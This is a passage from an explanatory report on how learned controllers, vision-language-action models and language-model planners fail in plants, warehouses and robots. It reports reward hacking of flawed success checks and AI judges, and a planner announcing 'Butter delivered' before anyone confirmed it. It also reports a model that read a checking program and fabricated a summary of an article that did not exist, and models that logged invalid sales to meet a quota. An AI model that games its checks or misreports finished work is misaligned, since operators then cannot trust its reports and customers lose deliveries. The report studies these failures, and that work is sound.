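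Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each of their detectors worked well on some tasks but performed close to chance or worse on at least one.

A more recent example also suggests that stronger search methods find loopholes that weaker ones miss. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in NetHack, a dungeon game, where the policy had to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down. To help it explore, the researchers added a reward based on a language model's assessment of its progress. Its recorded success rate was 40 per cent, which was unprecedented. But the policy had stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations. Other monsters then changed appearance at random, and when one looked like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. The success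 check had always had this flaw, but no earlier algorithm tested in the game had exploited it.

### Throughput, stock and delivery times

Warehouses and delivery networks run on numerical targets, and many of these leave something out. The three examples that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose a controller directs 100 warehouse robots and its reward is their average speed. Ninety robots use a main aisle, and ten need to join it from a side aisle. When the ten merge, the main traffic moves at 1.5 metres a second and the merging robots at 1.0, for an average of 1.45. If the controller keeps the ten robots stationary in the side aisle, the main traffic speeds up to 1.8 and the overall average rises to 1.62, but the orders those ten are carrying never leave the building. The same problem occurs in Pan and colleagues' highway example. Rewarding completed orders instead would remove the incentive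 to block the side aisle, though the controller could still prioritise small, nearby items over heavy ones at the back.

A restocking policy might lose points for every item in storage and for every order it can't fill. If the website hides products that have sold out, customers can't order them, so the policy loses no points for running out. Its data would also show low demand for the missing product, which would seem to justify not restocking it. The engineers could estimate the lost sales, but that estimate would be another proxy.

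A measured delivery time depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a parcel could leave as soon as it is ordered and arrive in 48 hours, or wait 24 hours for a direct truck and then take 30, arriving after 54. A system that starts the clock at dispatch records the second option as an improvement from 48 hours to 30, although the customer waits six hours longer. Starting the clock at the order corrects this error, but an average over delivered parcels still omits the ones that never arrive.

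Pan and colleagues use the term "errors of scope" for targets that cover only part of a system. In their example, a city measures speeds only on its highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, and so pushes congestion onto local streets. One of their traffic proxies measured speed only near the merge, and it also led to a sudden fall in the true reward. The roads were simulated, but the vehicles compete for shared space much as warehouse robots do, so a target for one part of a warehouse needs checking against the whole. Even the faster travel that Amazon quotes for DeepFleet is an indirect measure of orders shipped.

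### Rewards from models that watch the robot

Writing a reward formula for every robot task is slow, and so is asking people to judge thousands of clips. Researchers now often use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and outputs text, to score pictures of the robot against its instruction. That score becomes the proxy for success, and several papers from 2026 report that policies learn to exploit its errors.

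*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot trained to assemble a nut. At each step, a vision-language model checked whether the robot had succeeded, and it often marked the task complete too early. During training, the policy received more and more reward from these false positives but never completed the task.

The same thing happens with well-known general models. *SOLE-R1* (2026) compares how often the judge rates a robot as successful with how often the robot actually succeeds. When GPT-5 or Gemini was the judge, the most common failure was reward hacking, in which the robot found movements that raised its estimated progress without solving the task. The judges missed brief events, misread objects that were partly out of view and gave moderate scores when things were merely close together or lined up. The last mistake resembles the human evaluators' error with the claw.

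The paper's own judge, a model built for the purpose, failed differently. It usually detected that the robot had not succeeded, but its scores were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from. This failure is easier to handle in a factory because a robot that learns nothing gets a low score, which alerts its engineers to the problem. They could miss the problem if the judge wrongly gave the robot a high score.

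Training a model on robot data does not remove scoring errors. *RoboReward* (2026) tests Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed in part to estimate a robot's progress, on recordings of real robots. The model gave full marks to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but ended the run holding it in the air above the towel. It gave only two out of five to another robot that had succeeded in opening a drawer. Training a robot on these scores would reinforce the wrong behaviour in the first case and give too little reward for the right behaviour in the second.

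*MARVL* (2026) traces such errors to poor judgment of where things are, poor sensitivity to gradual progress and misread instructions. Its method guides the robot through a task in stages, and it did better than earlier vision-language rewards on a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Newer models may also judge more accurately than the ones in these studies. But a low error rate on ordinary recordings is not enough, because training pushes the policy toward situations that the judge gets wrong. A fair test has to train a policy on the judge's scores and then measure success another way, as *SOLE-R1* does.

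### Why are there so few public cases from working plants?

Almost all of these failures come from simulations or laboratories. One likely reason is that plants tightly restrict what their controllers can do. The cooling controller in the Trane trials operated under dozens of constraints, and the ENEOS controller moves its valves within fixed limits. A gap between the reward and what the owner wants does no harm if no permitted action exploits it. The constraints also cover many things that the reward leaves out, such as comfort.

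Limited optimisation probably helps too. The Trane controller forecast only a short way ahead and searched cautiously, so it could not have found a trick that needs hours of preparation. This argument is weaker for controllers trained in simulators, such as the one at ENEOS, because a simulator allows far more trial and error and may have flaws the controller can exploit.

Companies may also keep such cases to themselves, and a chemical manufacturer has more reason to do so than a university. Dharna and colleagues write that even researchers mostly share surprising behaviour as informal anecdotes, and 16 of the 26 accounts in their collection are newly documented.

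The most candid account from a plant, by Luo and colleagues, describes something close to an example of this. Their controller saved energy by relying on a mismatch between two temperature sensors. If the main sensor had been the wrong one, the same behaviour would have broken the temperature limit while the records showed that the plant was within it.

Another reason a controller can score well while failing is that nobody notices the failure. In the invented building, the only evidence was the fans' electricity use, and the engineers got into trouble because they weren't measuring it. If people can easily see a flaw in the data, they have probably already accounted for it in the reward.

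Constraints are the best-supported of these explanations, because the published designs show them directly. Nobody outside the companies can tell how many cases go unreported or unnoticed, so the short public record is only weak evidence that plants are free of the problem. The protection could also weaken as companies install more capable policies or relax limits for larger savings. A plant can easily check for reward hacking by comparing the reward with a measurement that isn't used to calculate it, such as the building's total electricity bill in the case of the cooling controller.

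## What happens when conditions differ from those the controller learned in?

A controller scored on exactly what its owner wants can still fail if what it learned about the plant is wrong. It learns from a simulator, past data or both, and each leaves things out. The plant also keeps changing after the controller starts running.

### Errors in simulators and learned models

Training a controller in a simulator is fast and doesn't damage real equipment, but every simulator simplifies reality. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists common simplifications. Most robot simulators treat an arm as perfectly rigid, although real arms bend and vibrate under load. These simulators also approximate friction and rarely include the battery, whose voltage drops when a robot accelerates hard. A controller can do very well in simulation just by exploiting such inaccuracies,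 and using it on a real robot can then be dangerous.

Optimisation finds these errors because it favours whatever looks best, and an error can make a bad action look good. Suppose a cooling plant has 100 possible settings that all use 400 kW, and a model forecasts each one with a random error of about 10 kW (one standard deviation). An optimiser picks the lowest forecast, which will be around 375 kW, but the plant still uses 400 kW. The controller in the Trane trials considered up to 100,000 settings at each step. With that many, the lowest forecast would be around 356 kW if the errors were independent, but the plant would still use 400 kW.

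Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) encountered an extreme case in *World Models*. They used a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. They trained a neural network on 10,000 games of random play to predict what would happen next, including whether the player would die. They then trained a controller entirely inside this learned model.

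In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters in the model from firing. If a fireball started to form, the controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving in a particular way. Neither trick works in the real game. The objective, staying alive, was correct, but the model incorrectly predicted which movements would achieve it.

The size of the failure depended on how random the model's predictions were, which Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust. With very little randomness, the controller survived 2,086 steps on average in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than the 210 that random moves achieve. With much more randomness, it survived 918 steps in the model and 1,092 in the real game. The added randomness made tricks work only some of the time, so they earned less and the controller had to learn to dodge. Still more randomness made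 the model too hard to learn from, and average survival in the real game fell to 753 steps.

Scores inside the model were highest where the real results were worst, so Ha and Schmidhuber could not use them to choose the best setting. They found it by playing 100 real games at each setting. Engineers can't test a chemical plant's controller this way because they can't risk 100 failures.

### Varying the simulator

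Engineers often respond with domain randomisation, which means training in many slightly different simulators so that the real world looks like one more variation. Tobin and colleagues (2017) used it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* to train a network that locates objects in camera images. For every simulated image, they changed the textures, lights, camera position, image noise, and the number and shape of irrelevant objects on the table. But they kept the table's height fixed, so the training did not prepare the network for a taller table.

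Engineers might not know how long the water tank's valve takes to open, so they could train a policy with delays from two to ten seconds to keep it from relying on one exact delay. But they have to choose the range carefully. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a range that is too narrow can miss the real conditions, and one that is too wide wastes some of the network's capacity. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped a controller work in reality, but too much variation made the transfer less successful. Similarly, a tank policy trained to cope with a sixty-second delay might adjust the valve too cautiously to work well with the real, shorter delay.

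More fundamentally, randomisation changes only the numbers inside the simulator. A survey also titled *World Models* (2026) points out that the underlying physics, including assumptions such as rigid bodies, stays fixed and may not match reality. If the tank's simulator doesn't model foam, varying the valve delay won't teach a policy what a level sensor reads when foam covers it. *Physical AI* concludes that engineers have to test the transfer to the real world directly, and that success under carefully calibrated conditions doesn't guarantee success elsewhere.

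### What old plant data leave out

Many plants have years of records that a controller could learn from instead of a simulator, but these mostly show what happened under one routine. If operators always opened the tank's valve to about 40 per cent when the level fell to 1.9 metres, the controller can learn almost nothing from the records about what would happen if it opened the valve to 90 per cent at that level.

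The records can also be misleading about actions they do contain. Suppose a building's control program starts a second chiller only on hot days. The data will show that rooms are warmest when both chillers run, and a model trained on it could wrongly predict that starting the second chiller heats the rooms. In the Trane trials, a fixed routine caused a related fault, in which the early networks learned to ignore the controller's actions.

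Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy from stored data alone. The usual method estimates the total reward that should follow from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. For actions missing from the data, the estimate is close to a guess, so picking the highest one favors actions whose value was guessed too high. A policy learning on a live machine would try the overrated action, get a poor result and correct the estimate. Offline training can't make that correction because the policy never tries the action.

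Conservative methods lower the estimates for actions that the data don't support. In this invented example for the tank, the penalty is six points:

| Valve opening | In the records? | True value | Estimate | Estimate after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | No | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| 90% | No | 2 | 13 | 7 |

The penalty keeps the policy from choosing 90 per cent, the worst option. The policy instead chooses 40 per cent, as the operators did, and misses the better setting at 60. In practice the penalty isn't a fixed number. Conservative Q-learning, a well-known version, adds a term to the training that lowers high estimates in general and raises the estimates for recorded actions.

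This caution suits a plant in which a bad action is expensive, but it limits how far the policy can improve on the people it learned from. The caution also protects only against unfamiliar actions. If the plant has changed since the data were recorded, a familiar action may have a different result, and the penalty does not apply to it.

One compromise is to train the controller on an approximate model first, then adapt it on the real process. Bloor and colleagues describe work by Petsagkourakis and others that did this for bioprocesses, which run in batches. The policy adjusted from one batch to the next and outperformed a model predictive controller because it coped better with the model's errors. The policy still has to perform well enough in the early batches to justify the risk of running it on the real process.

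### Wear, fouling and new raw materials

A controller that matches its plant on the first day may not match it a year later. Deposits build up inside a heat exchanger (fouling), so the same flow of coolant removes less heat. Robot joints loosen with use. A new supplier's raw material may be wetter than any in the records, so a dryer will need more heat. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulators typically leave out wear, and that a robot's performance may drift or its movements may become unstable as its physical properties change.

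Conventional control loops handle some changes in conditions well. Suppose a loop holds a reactor at 80 °C and its heat exchanger slowly fouls. The PID controller's integral term, which builds up while the temperature is above target, keeps opening the coolant valve until the temperature is back at 80. Bloor and colleagues observe that standard reinforcement learning methods don't have this kind of correction built in. A policy that learned on a clean exchanger might open the valve to its usual position, let the temperature settle at 83 and leave it there. This is a good reason to have the policy choose setpoints and let a conventional loop control the valve.

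Neither kind of controller can correct for a drifting sensor on its own. If the tank's level sensor drifts until it reads 30 centimetres low, a perfect controller will keep the reading at two metres while the water is actually at 2.3 metres, and the records will show no error. Retraining on recent data doesn't help, because those data contain the same false readings. Recalibrating the sensor fixes the readings but introduces another sudden change, as it did in the cooling trials.

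Retraining works better when the sensors are working properly and the process has changed. Bloor and colleagues describe a system by Zhang and Li in which an RL agent keeps updating the model inside a conventional controller, for example as a catalyst loses its activity. Some changes need no retraining, and Yokogawa reported that this was true of the plant modifications at ENEOS Materials.

### Demand shocks and ordering swings

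In logistics, the biggest changes come from customers. In March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic closed workplaces and schools, shoppers in many countries emptied the shelves of toilet paper, pasta and hand sanitiser, while sales of office clothes and petrol fell. Forecasting models trained on earlier years, when nothing similar had happened, ordered too little of some goods and too much of others, and staff had to override them. The sales history then included those unusual months, and a model could treat them as a normal spring.

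A spreadsheet that projects last year's sales fails in the same way, so machine learning was not the root of the problem. People also made this mistake. Carmakers cut their orders for computer chips that spring, chipmakers gave the capacity to electronics companies, and car factories later stood idle when demand for cars recovered sooner than expected.

A shock also grows as it moves along a supply chain, which is known as the bullwhip effect. Imagine a shop, a warehouse and a factory that each keep enough stock for two weeks at the latest week's demand, and receive their orders within the week. Customers who have been buying 100 boxes a week start to buy 110 and continue at that rate.

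| | Customers buy | Shop orders | Warehouse orders | Factory orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Week 1 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| Week 2 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

In week 1 the shop replaces the 110 boxes it sold and adds 20, because two weeks' stock is now 220 boxes instead of 200. The warehouse treats all 130 as the new demand and applies the same rule. Each business follows a sensible rule, but by the time orders reach the factory's own suppliers, a 10 per cent rise has become a 270 per cent rise. A week later, those orders stop completely. Real companies smooth their forecasts to dampen these swings, but delivery delays make the swings worse.

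A learned restocking policy that raises its stock targets when demand rises can cause the same swings. If the factory in this example trained a forecasting model on the orders it receives, the model would predict very unstable demand, even though customers changed how much they buy only once, by ten boxes. Sharing the shop's sales figures with the factory removes much of the error, because the factory no longer has to infer demand from someone else's orders.

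### How one mistake leads to the next

A weather forecast can be wrong without changing the weather, but a controller's mistakes carry over into the situations it has to handle next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get for a policy that learns by copying an expert. Suppose that, in the situations the expert encounters, the policy chooses a wrong action with probability ε. The task takes T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Then

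extra cost compared with the expert ≤ T² × ε

If mistakes had no effect on later steps, a policy with an error rate of 1 per cent would make 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake on average over 100 steps. The bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows a policy that is 99 per cent accurate to fail at every step.

That is a worst case. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the same rate of growth, which assumes that the first mistake ruins every later step. Under this assumption, the policy has a 63 per cent chance of making a mistake in the 100 steps and loses about 37 of them on average. In a 10-step task, it would lose about half a step on average. The expected loss is about seventy times larger for a task ten times longer, which is why a robot can perform short movements reliably and still fail at a long assembly job.

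The outcome is much better if mistakes are easy to recover from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra cost is at most u × T × ε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If a mistake adds at most three steps, the limit for the same task is 3 × 100 × 0.01 = 3. But this result requires the 1 per cent error rate to hold in the situations that the policy itself gets into.

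Their training method, DAgger, is designed to achieve that. They run the policy, record the situations it reaches, ask the expert what to do in each one, add the answers to the training data and repeat. For industry, the drawback is that someone has to run a half-trained policy to find out what mistakes it makes. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on video games. The Siemens packaging team, which used a real robot, had people demonstrate recoveries instead.

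The quadratic bound relies on counting each action as right or wrong. That does not suit robots and valves, whose actions vary continuously, because a controller might open a valve to 40.3 per cent where the expert would choose 40. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for such actions the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error that grows by 5 per cent at each step is about 130 times its original size after 100 steps and about 17,000 times after 200. Quadratic growth would only quadruple the error between steps 100 and 200.

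The result applies even to plants that settle by themselves after a disturbance. The proof uses two such plants that look the same in the expert's data but need opposite corrections. A policy that copies the expert closely will stabilise one and destabilise the other. In a simulation of a plant designed to be hard in this way, sending no commands ended up working better than any learned policy.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove this only for policies with a simple structure, roughly those whose actions vary smoothly with the current state and contain at most a fixed amount of random noise. Planning actions in batches, as many vision-language-action models do, can avoid the problem, as can demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. But if the plant is unstable, meaning it does not return to normal when left alone, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can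 rule out exponential error growth for every plant. An engineer therefore needs to know whether a plant is stable before trusting a policy learned from demonstrations.

### Robots with a moved camera

Researchers have measured the effect of changed conditions most thoroughly in vision-language-action models. Many of their tests build on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one thing at a time, such as the camera angle or the lighting, while keeping the task the same. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran newer models on the same test. The table gives success rates in per cent for two models from each study.

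| What changed | π0 (2025 test) | OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | GR00T-N1.7 (2026 test) | π0.5 (2026 test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | 97 | 98 | 97 |
| Camera | 16 | 60 | 64 | 71 |
| Robot's starting position | 7 | 37 | 38 | 75 |
| Lighting | 80 | 86 | 95 | 97 |
| Object layout | 70 | 77 | 75 | 86 |
| Wording | 61 | 82 | 84 | 86 |

Under normal conditions the four models perform almost equally, so the standard score is little help in predicting which one will cope with a change. The newer models have nearly solved changes in lighting, but changes in camera position still cause many failures, probably because moving the camera changes how a point in the image relates to a point in space, so the robot reaches for the wrong place. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96 per cent success for its model with changed starting positions but 61 per cent with changed cameras.

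A model that ignores its instructions will also be unaffected by rewording, so steady success under rewording does not prove that a model follows them. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, and its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they told models to pick up the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to reach for the soup. In a factory, such a robot could pass tests that asked for the usual part, then fail when asked for a different one. In a separate test by Wang and colleagues that used only paraphrased instructions, six models scored between 51 and 82 per cent.

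*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to what goes wrong with machinery. It kept the tasks the same and changed only the robot's hardware and setup, with faults such as a bumped camera, worn gripper pads or a control loop running at the wrong speed. Average success across eight models fell from 93 per cent to 77 per cent at medium severity and 51 per cent at the highest. Only the mildest changes, such as a camera twisted by two degrees, did little harm.

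Robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. Cui and colleagues also compared OpenVLA-OFT with a version that had extra training on altered images. When the camera was twisted, the extra training raised success from 70 to 87 per cent. But when there was an error in the calibration between camera and arm, which doesn't alter the picture, the training made no real difference (67 per cent without it, 66 with it).

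*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with added faults such as blurred images, delayed commands and distracting text in the instructions. The models normally succeed in 79 to 97 per cent of attempts, but with the faults added they averaged between 40 and 63 per cent. With distracting text, two of the models failed almost every time, while the other five kept well over half of their normal success rate.

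The two benchmarks gave different results for errors in the robot's reported hand position. Chen and colleagues found these errors among the most damaging faults, while Cui and colleagues found they made no difference as long as the arm's own controller still had the true position. Both tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference, and a buyer would have to test the fault on the actual robot.

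Nearly all of these figures come from simulation, but the few trials on physical robots gave similar results. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a delicate headphone task with the camera in a position not used in training. A policy trained on several other views succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts, and an improved method in 14. The improved method succeeded in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task, which needs less precision. In *Mask World Model* (2026), the most robust policy tested on four real tasks succeeded 56 per cent of the time under changed lighting and 43 per cent with objects of a different colour.

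A factory can bolt down its cameras and control its lighting, which a household cannot, so these averages probably overstate the failures in a well-kept robot cell. They are a better guide to failures after conditions in the cell change, such as when a forklift knocks the camera mount.

### Can a controller detect unfamiliar conditions?

A controller that recognised unfamiliar conditions could slow down or call an operator. A common way to recognise them is to watch for disagreement between several networks, as the Trane controller did. The networks tend to agree where they have plenty of data and diverge where they have little, so disagreement is a useful warning of a new combination of readings.

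Measuring disagreement between networks fails when they all make the same mistake. If none of the networks' predictions depend on the controller's actions, as happened with early versions in the Trane trials, the networks disagree by the same amount for every candidate action, so their disagreement can't identify the untested ones. Ten networks trained in a simulator without foam will all be wrong about foam, and may agree closely. Ha and Schmidhuber's model, at its least random setting, wrongly predicted with near certainty that the monsters would not fire. They write that models that estimate their own uncertainty help with this problem but do not fully solve it.

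Conformal methods base the margin of error on a model's past errors. Suppose engineers compare 99 temperature forecasts with the actual temperatures and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 0.4 °F, they add 0.4 °F to each new forecast. The true temperature will then stay at or below the result at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the model works. It holds even for an inaccurate model, although the margin will be wide.

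The method requires that the new cases and the 99 old ones could equally well have come in any order. Fouling or a new raw material breaks this condition. An optimiser can break it too, because it picks the actions with the most favourable forecasts, which are more likely than most to be wrong. Some versions of the method widen the margin after every miss, which can restore the long-run average, but only after the misses have happened.

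The 90 per cent is also an average. A margin could hold in only 14 per cent of the hottest 5 per cent of hours in a year and still average 90 per cent overall, if it held in 94 per cent of the other hours. A cooling plant is closest to its limits in those hottest hours. Engineers can calibrate a separate margin for hot weather if they anticipate the need for one and have records of enough hot days.

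Both methods are worth having because they need few resources and catch many ordinary surprises. Neither can detect an error that is also present in the data used to check it. If the tank's level sensor reads 30 centimetres low, the networks' predictions will be similar, the forecasts will match the readings and the conformal margin will be narrow. Finding the error requires a separate measurement, such as one from a float switch or a dipstick.

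## What changes when a language model directs the machine?

A language model receives its goal as a sentence, whereas most of the controllers described so far received theirs as numbers. For example, a wheeled warehouse robot with one arm might be told, "Bring the blue crate from rack 3 to packing, and tell Priya when it's there." A new employee would need no further explanation, but the instruction leaves out nearly everything that makes the job safe, including the crate's weight, its contents and which floors the robot's wheels can cross.

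### From a sentence to a movement

In one design, the language model is a planner that calls software functions. Engineers first write a system prompt, a standing text that describes the robot, its rules and those functions. Given this text, the instruction and a camera image, the model might call "go to rack 3". Conventional software drives the robot there and returns a new image, and the cycle repeats until the last call sends Priya a message. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test language models on a small wheeled robot, with functions for driving, turning, taking photos, reading a map and messaging people.

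A vision-language-action model outputs movements directly, without first writing a plan, so the words "blue crate" help only if training linked them to reaching for blue crates.

Some robots combine the two. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a vision-language-action model that can make a humanoid robot pick up a watering can, walk to some shelves and put the can in a green bin. For jobs that last several minutes, a planner called Gemini Robotics ER 2 works out the steps, passes them to the action model and tracks progress on video.

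A language model that directs a machine needs faster software to carry out its plans. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study published by Anthropic, estimates that balancing a four-legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, while a language model produces one every few seconds. Even with the simulator paused to wait for each command, the best model completed only 5.5 per cent of kitchen tasks when it had to specify every movement of a robot arm's hand. The models, which included Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4, did far better when they supervised a vision-language-action model.

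These limits are changing quickly. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) reports that the most capable models now come close to the maximum score on real pick-and-place tests without any robot training. The agents look through a camera and write control programs that call the arm's built-in movement functions.

### Where the objective lies

The cooling controller's objective was a formula that engineers could read and criticise, but only part of the crate robot's objective is written down. The instruction specifies the crate and the destination, and the system prompt might add that the arm can lift 10 kilograms and that people have right of way. For anything else, the robot relies on habits its language model learned in training.

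A vision-language-action model learns its habits mainly from demonstrations. If the people who recorded them always swung crates over the conveyor belt, the robot will tend to do the same, even though no instruction mentions it. A planner's habits come from web text and from later training that often rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming. Engineers can discover these habits only by testing, and they have to test again when the supplier updates the model.

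The managers in the Trane trials could not list every unacceptable condition in advance. A language model directing the machine might fill in the missing ones, because it has been trained on a large share of human writing.

### Limits that nobody stated

A language model may send a wheeled warehouse robot down a route with steps. The robot in *Butter-Bench* tried to drive down stairs until its developers added to the prompt that it had wheels, and then it began to avoid stairs. Sharrock and colleagues point out that nobody could write down every such limit for a more complex machine.

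The danger may also lie in the surroundings. Moving the crate is routine unless it holds open tins of solvent and the route passes a heater. Sun and Zhang built test cases in which the instruction sounds harmless and only the camera image reveals the hazard. For example, turning on a switch is safe unless it powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk. They criticise earlier benchmarks, including SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test of simulated household robots, because the danger is almost always in the wording of the request, which makes these tests little different from tests for a chatbot.

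In simulation, agents received 17 harmless requests in hazardous scenes. GPT-6 Astra caused an unsafe outcome in 12 of the 17 at its lowest reasoning setting and in 16 at its highest. GPT-6.1 Terra did so in 14 and GPT-6 Sol in all 17. No agent declined or asked for confirmation. The remaining runs ended safely only because the agent tried the task and failed, so Astra's worse result at its highest setting probably reflects better control of the arm rather than worse judgment.

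The same thing happened in a single trial on a real arm. Asked to wipe an object, GPT-6 Astra rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, although the wrist camera had clearly shown the module beforehand. These figures show that very recent models cannot be relied on to check a scene before acting. They don't show how often ordinary warehouse jobs would go wrong, because Sun and Zhang chose every scene for its hazard.

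Stating a limit doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a set of physical safety tests from Google DeepMind. In one part, models are given 164 generated images paired with limits such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg" and must point to objects the robot can handle. Models from September 2025 broke the stated limit in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. The best performers, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had the most trouble with limits that depend on the gripper's shape and type. The images were designed to be difficult, but the task is realistic for the crate robot, which has to judge from a photo whether a closed crate weighs more than 10 kilograms.

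### Losing track of the machine and its surroundings

If someone moves the blue crate to rack 5, the planner's map will still show it on rack 3. The planner has to detect that the crate is missing and request its new location, instead of taking the nearest blue object.

*Butter-Bench* tests this with a task in which a person has left the place marked on the map. The task is part of an office butter delivery, which the researchers ran in five separate parts and as a whole. Six models from 2025 made five attempts at each task, and three people did the same tasks by controlling the robot remotely through the same functions.

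| Task | Best model's success | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 80% | 100% |
| Notice that the person has moved | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the person confirms pickup | 20% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short moves | 60% | 100% |
| Complete the whole delivery | 40% | 100% |

Averaged over all six tasks, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the people 95 per cent. A version of Gemini with extra training for robots scored only 27 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60 per cent on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute the models' successes on that task to luck. The models kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, regardless of walls, and failed moves sometimes happened to carry the robot around the corner.

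Newer models still have this weakness. Berman and colleagues tested models on eleven navigation tasks, in which they steered a four-legged robot using a ready-made walking controller. In one task, the software secretly altered the model's commands so that the robot drifted off course. In another, invisible walls blocked the direct path. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 54 out of 100 overall. Models failed when they had to remember a layout or keep track of the robot's position.

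An upgrade can also improve one skill while making another worse. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, but it scored 3 per cent with the invisible walls, compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.6. A warehouse that tested only turns would have missed this decline.

### Reporting a job done when it isn't

The crate robot has to deliver the crate and then send a message, and sending the message is much easier. In *Butter-Bench*, Grok 4 sent "Butter delivered at your location!" and started back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could confirm they had taken the butter. If warehouse software closes an order when the message arrives, a failed delivery may go unnoticed until a customer complains.

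Sometimes the model can't tell whether it has finished a task. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, call this one of the hardest problems in robotics. When their July 2026 model had to sort video frames into five levels of progress, from just started to nearly complete, it was right 57.4 per cent of the time. It was better at finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. An error of one second could matter a lot for a valve that is filling a tank, even though it hardly matters for a crate on a table.

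A false report can also be specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues measured how often deployed models game their tasks in eight settings, which covered office work, programming and multiple-choice questions but no machinery. In one, the model had to complete several tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program, which checked only that every task had an answer in the right format, and then invented a summary of an article that did not exist. In another setting, models recorded invalid sales to reach a quota.

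The study covered models up to the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and every frontier model it tested gamed at least some of the time in most settings. To look for a cause, the researchers compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning that trains models to reason. The rate of gaming rose by between 32 and 170 per cent. On average it rose by 43 per cent in settings without programming and 301 per cent in settings with it. Some of this increase reflects greater skill, because before the training the models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a task to cheat.

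A robot planner would probably behave similarly, since planners are often built on the same kind of model and can falsely report "delivered" as easily as they can write a fake summary. But a warehouse can check a delivery with a scale or a barcode scanner, which is harder to fool than a program that only looks for text. These office tests can't show how often planners game physical tasks.

### Sound reasoning, unsafe movement

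Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, but it is risky for a supervisor to treat sensible reasoning as a sign that the action will be sensible too. In an example from Jindal and colleagues, a model had to point to objects that a robot could touch, under the rule that its gripper must not touch anything hot from friction. The model's reasoning correctly identified a smoking rope and stated that the robot must avoid it, but the model then gave the rope's coordinates as its answer. It had misread the request as asking for objects that break the rule.

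No robot arm moved in that test. In the warehouse, the equivalent would be a planner that writes in its reasoning that the left-hand crate is leaking but then sends that crate's position to the grasping software. Someone who read only the reasoning would approve the plan.

The same study found that models handle danger better in words than in images or actions. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 per cent at identifying the most likely injury in written scenarios based on US hospital reports. The top score was 74 per cent on questions about how a particular action would change the risk. Accuracy also fell when models watched videos instead of reading, and it fell much more for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 than for Gemini.

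A little extra training may fix part of this problem. Jindal and colleagues trained a model on 200 extra examples in which the reasoning lists every object and marks each one as allowed or forbidden before the model points. It broke fewer limits than any of the major models they tested, and its reasoning was half as long. But the training examples came from the same process as the test, so the improvement may not carry over fully to a real warehouse.

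A model can also reason well and still fail because the robot moves badly. In *Butter-Bench*, a model tried to warn its developers about some stairs by driving the robot closer to photograph them, and the robot went over the edge.

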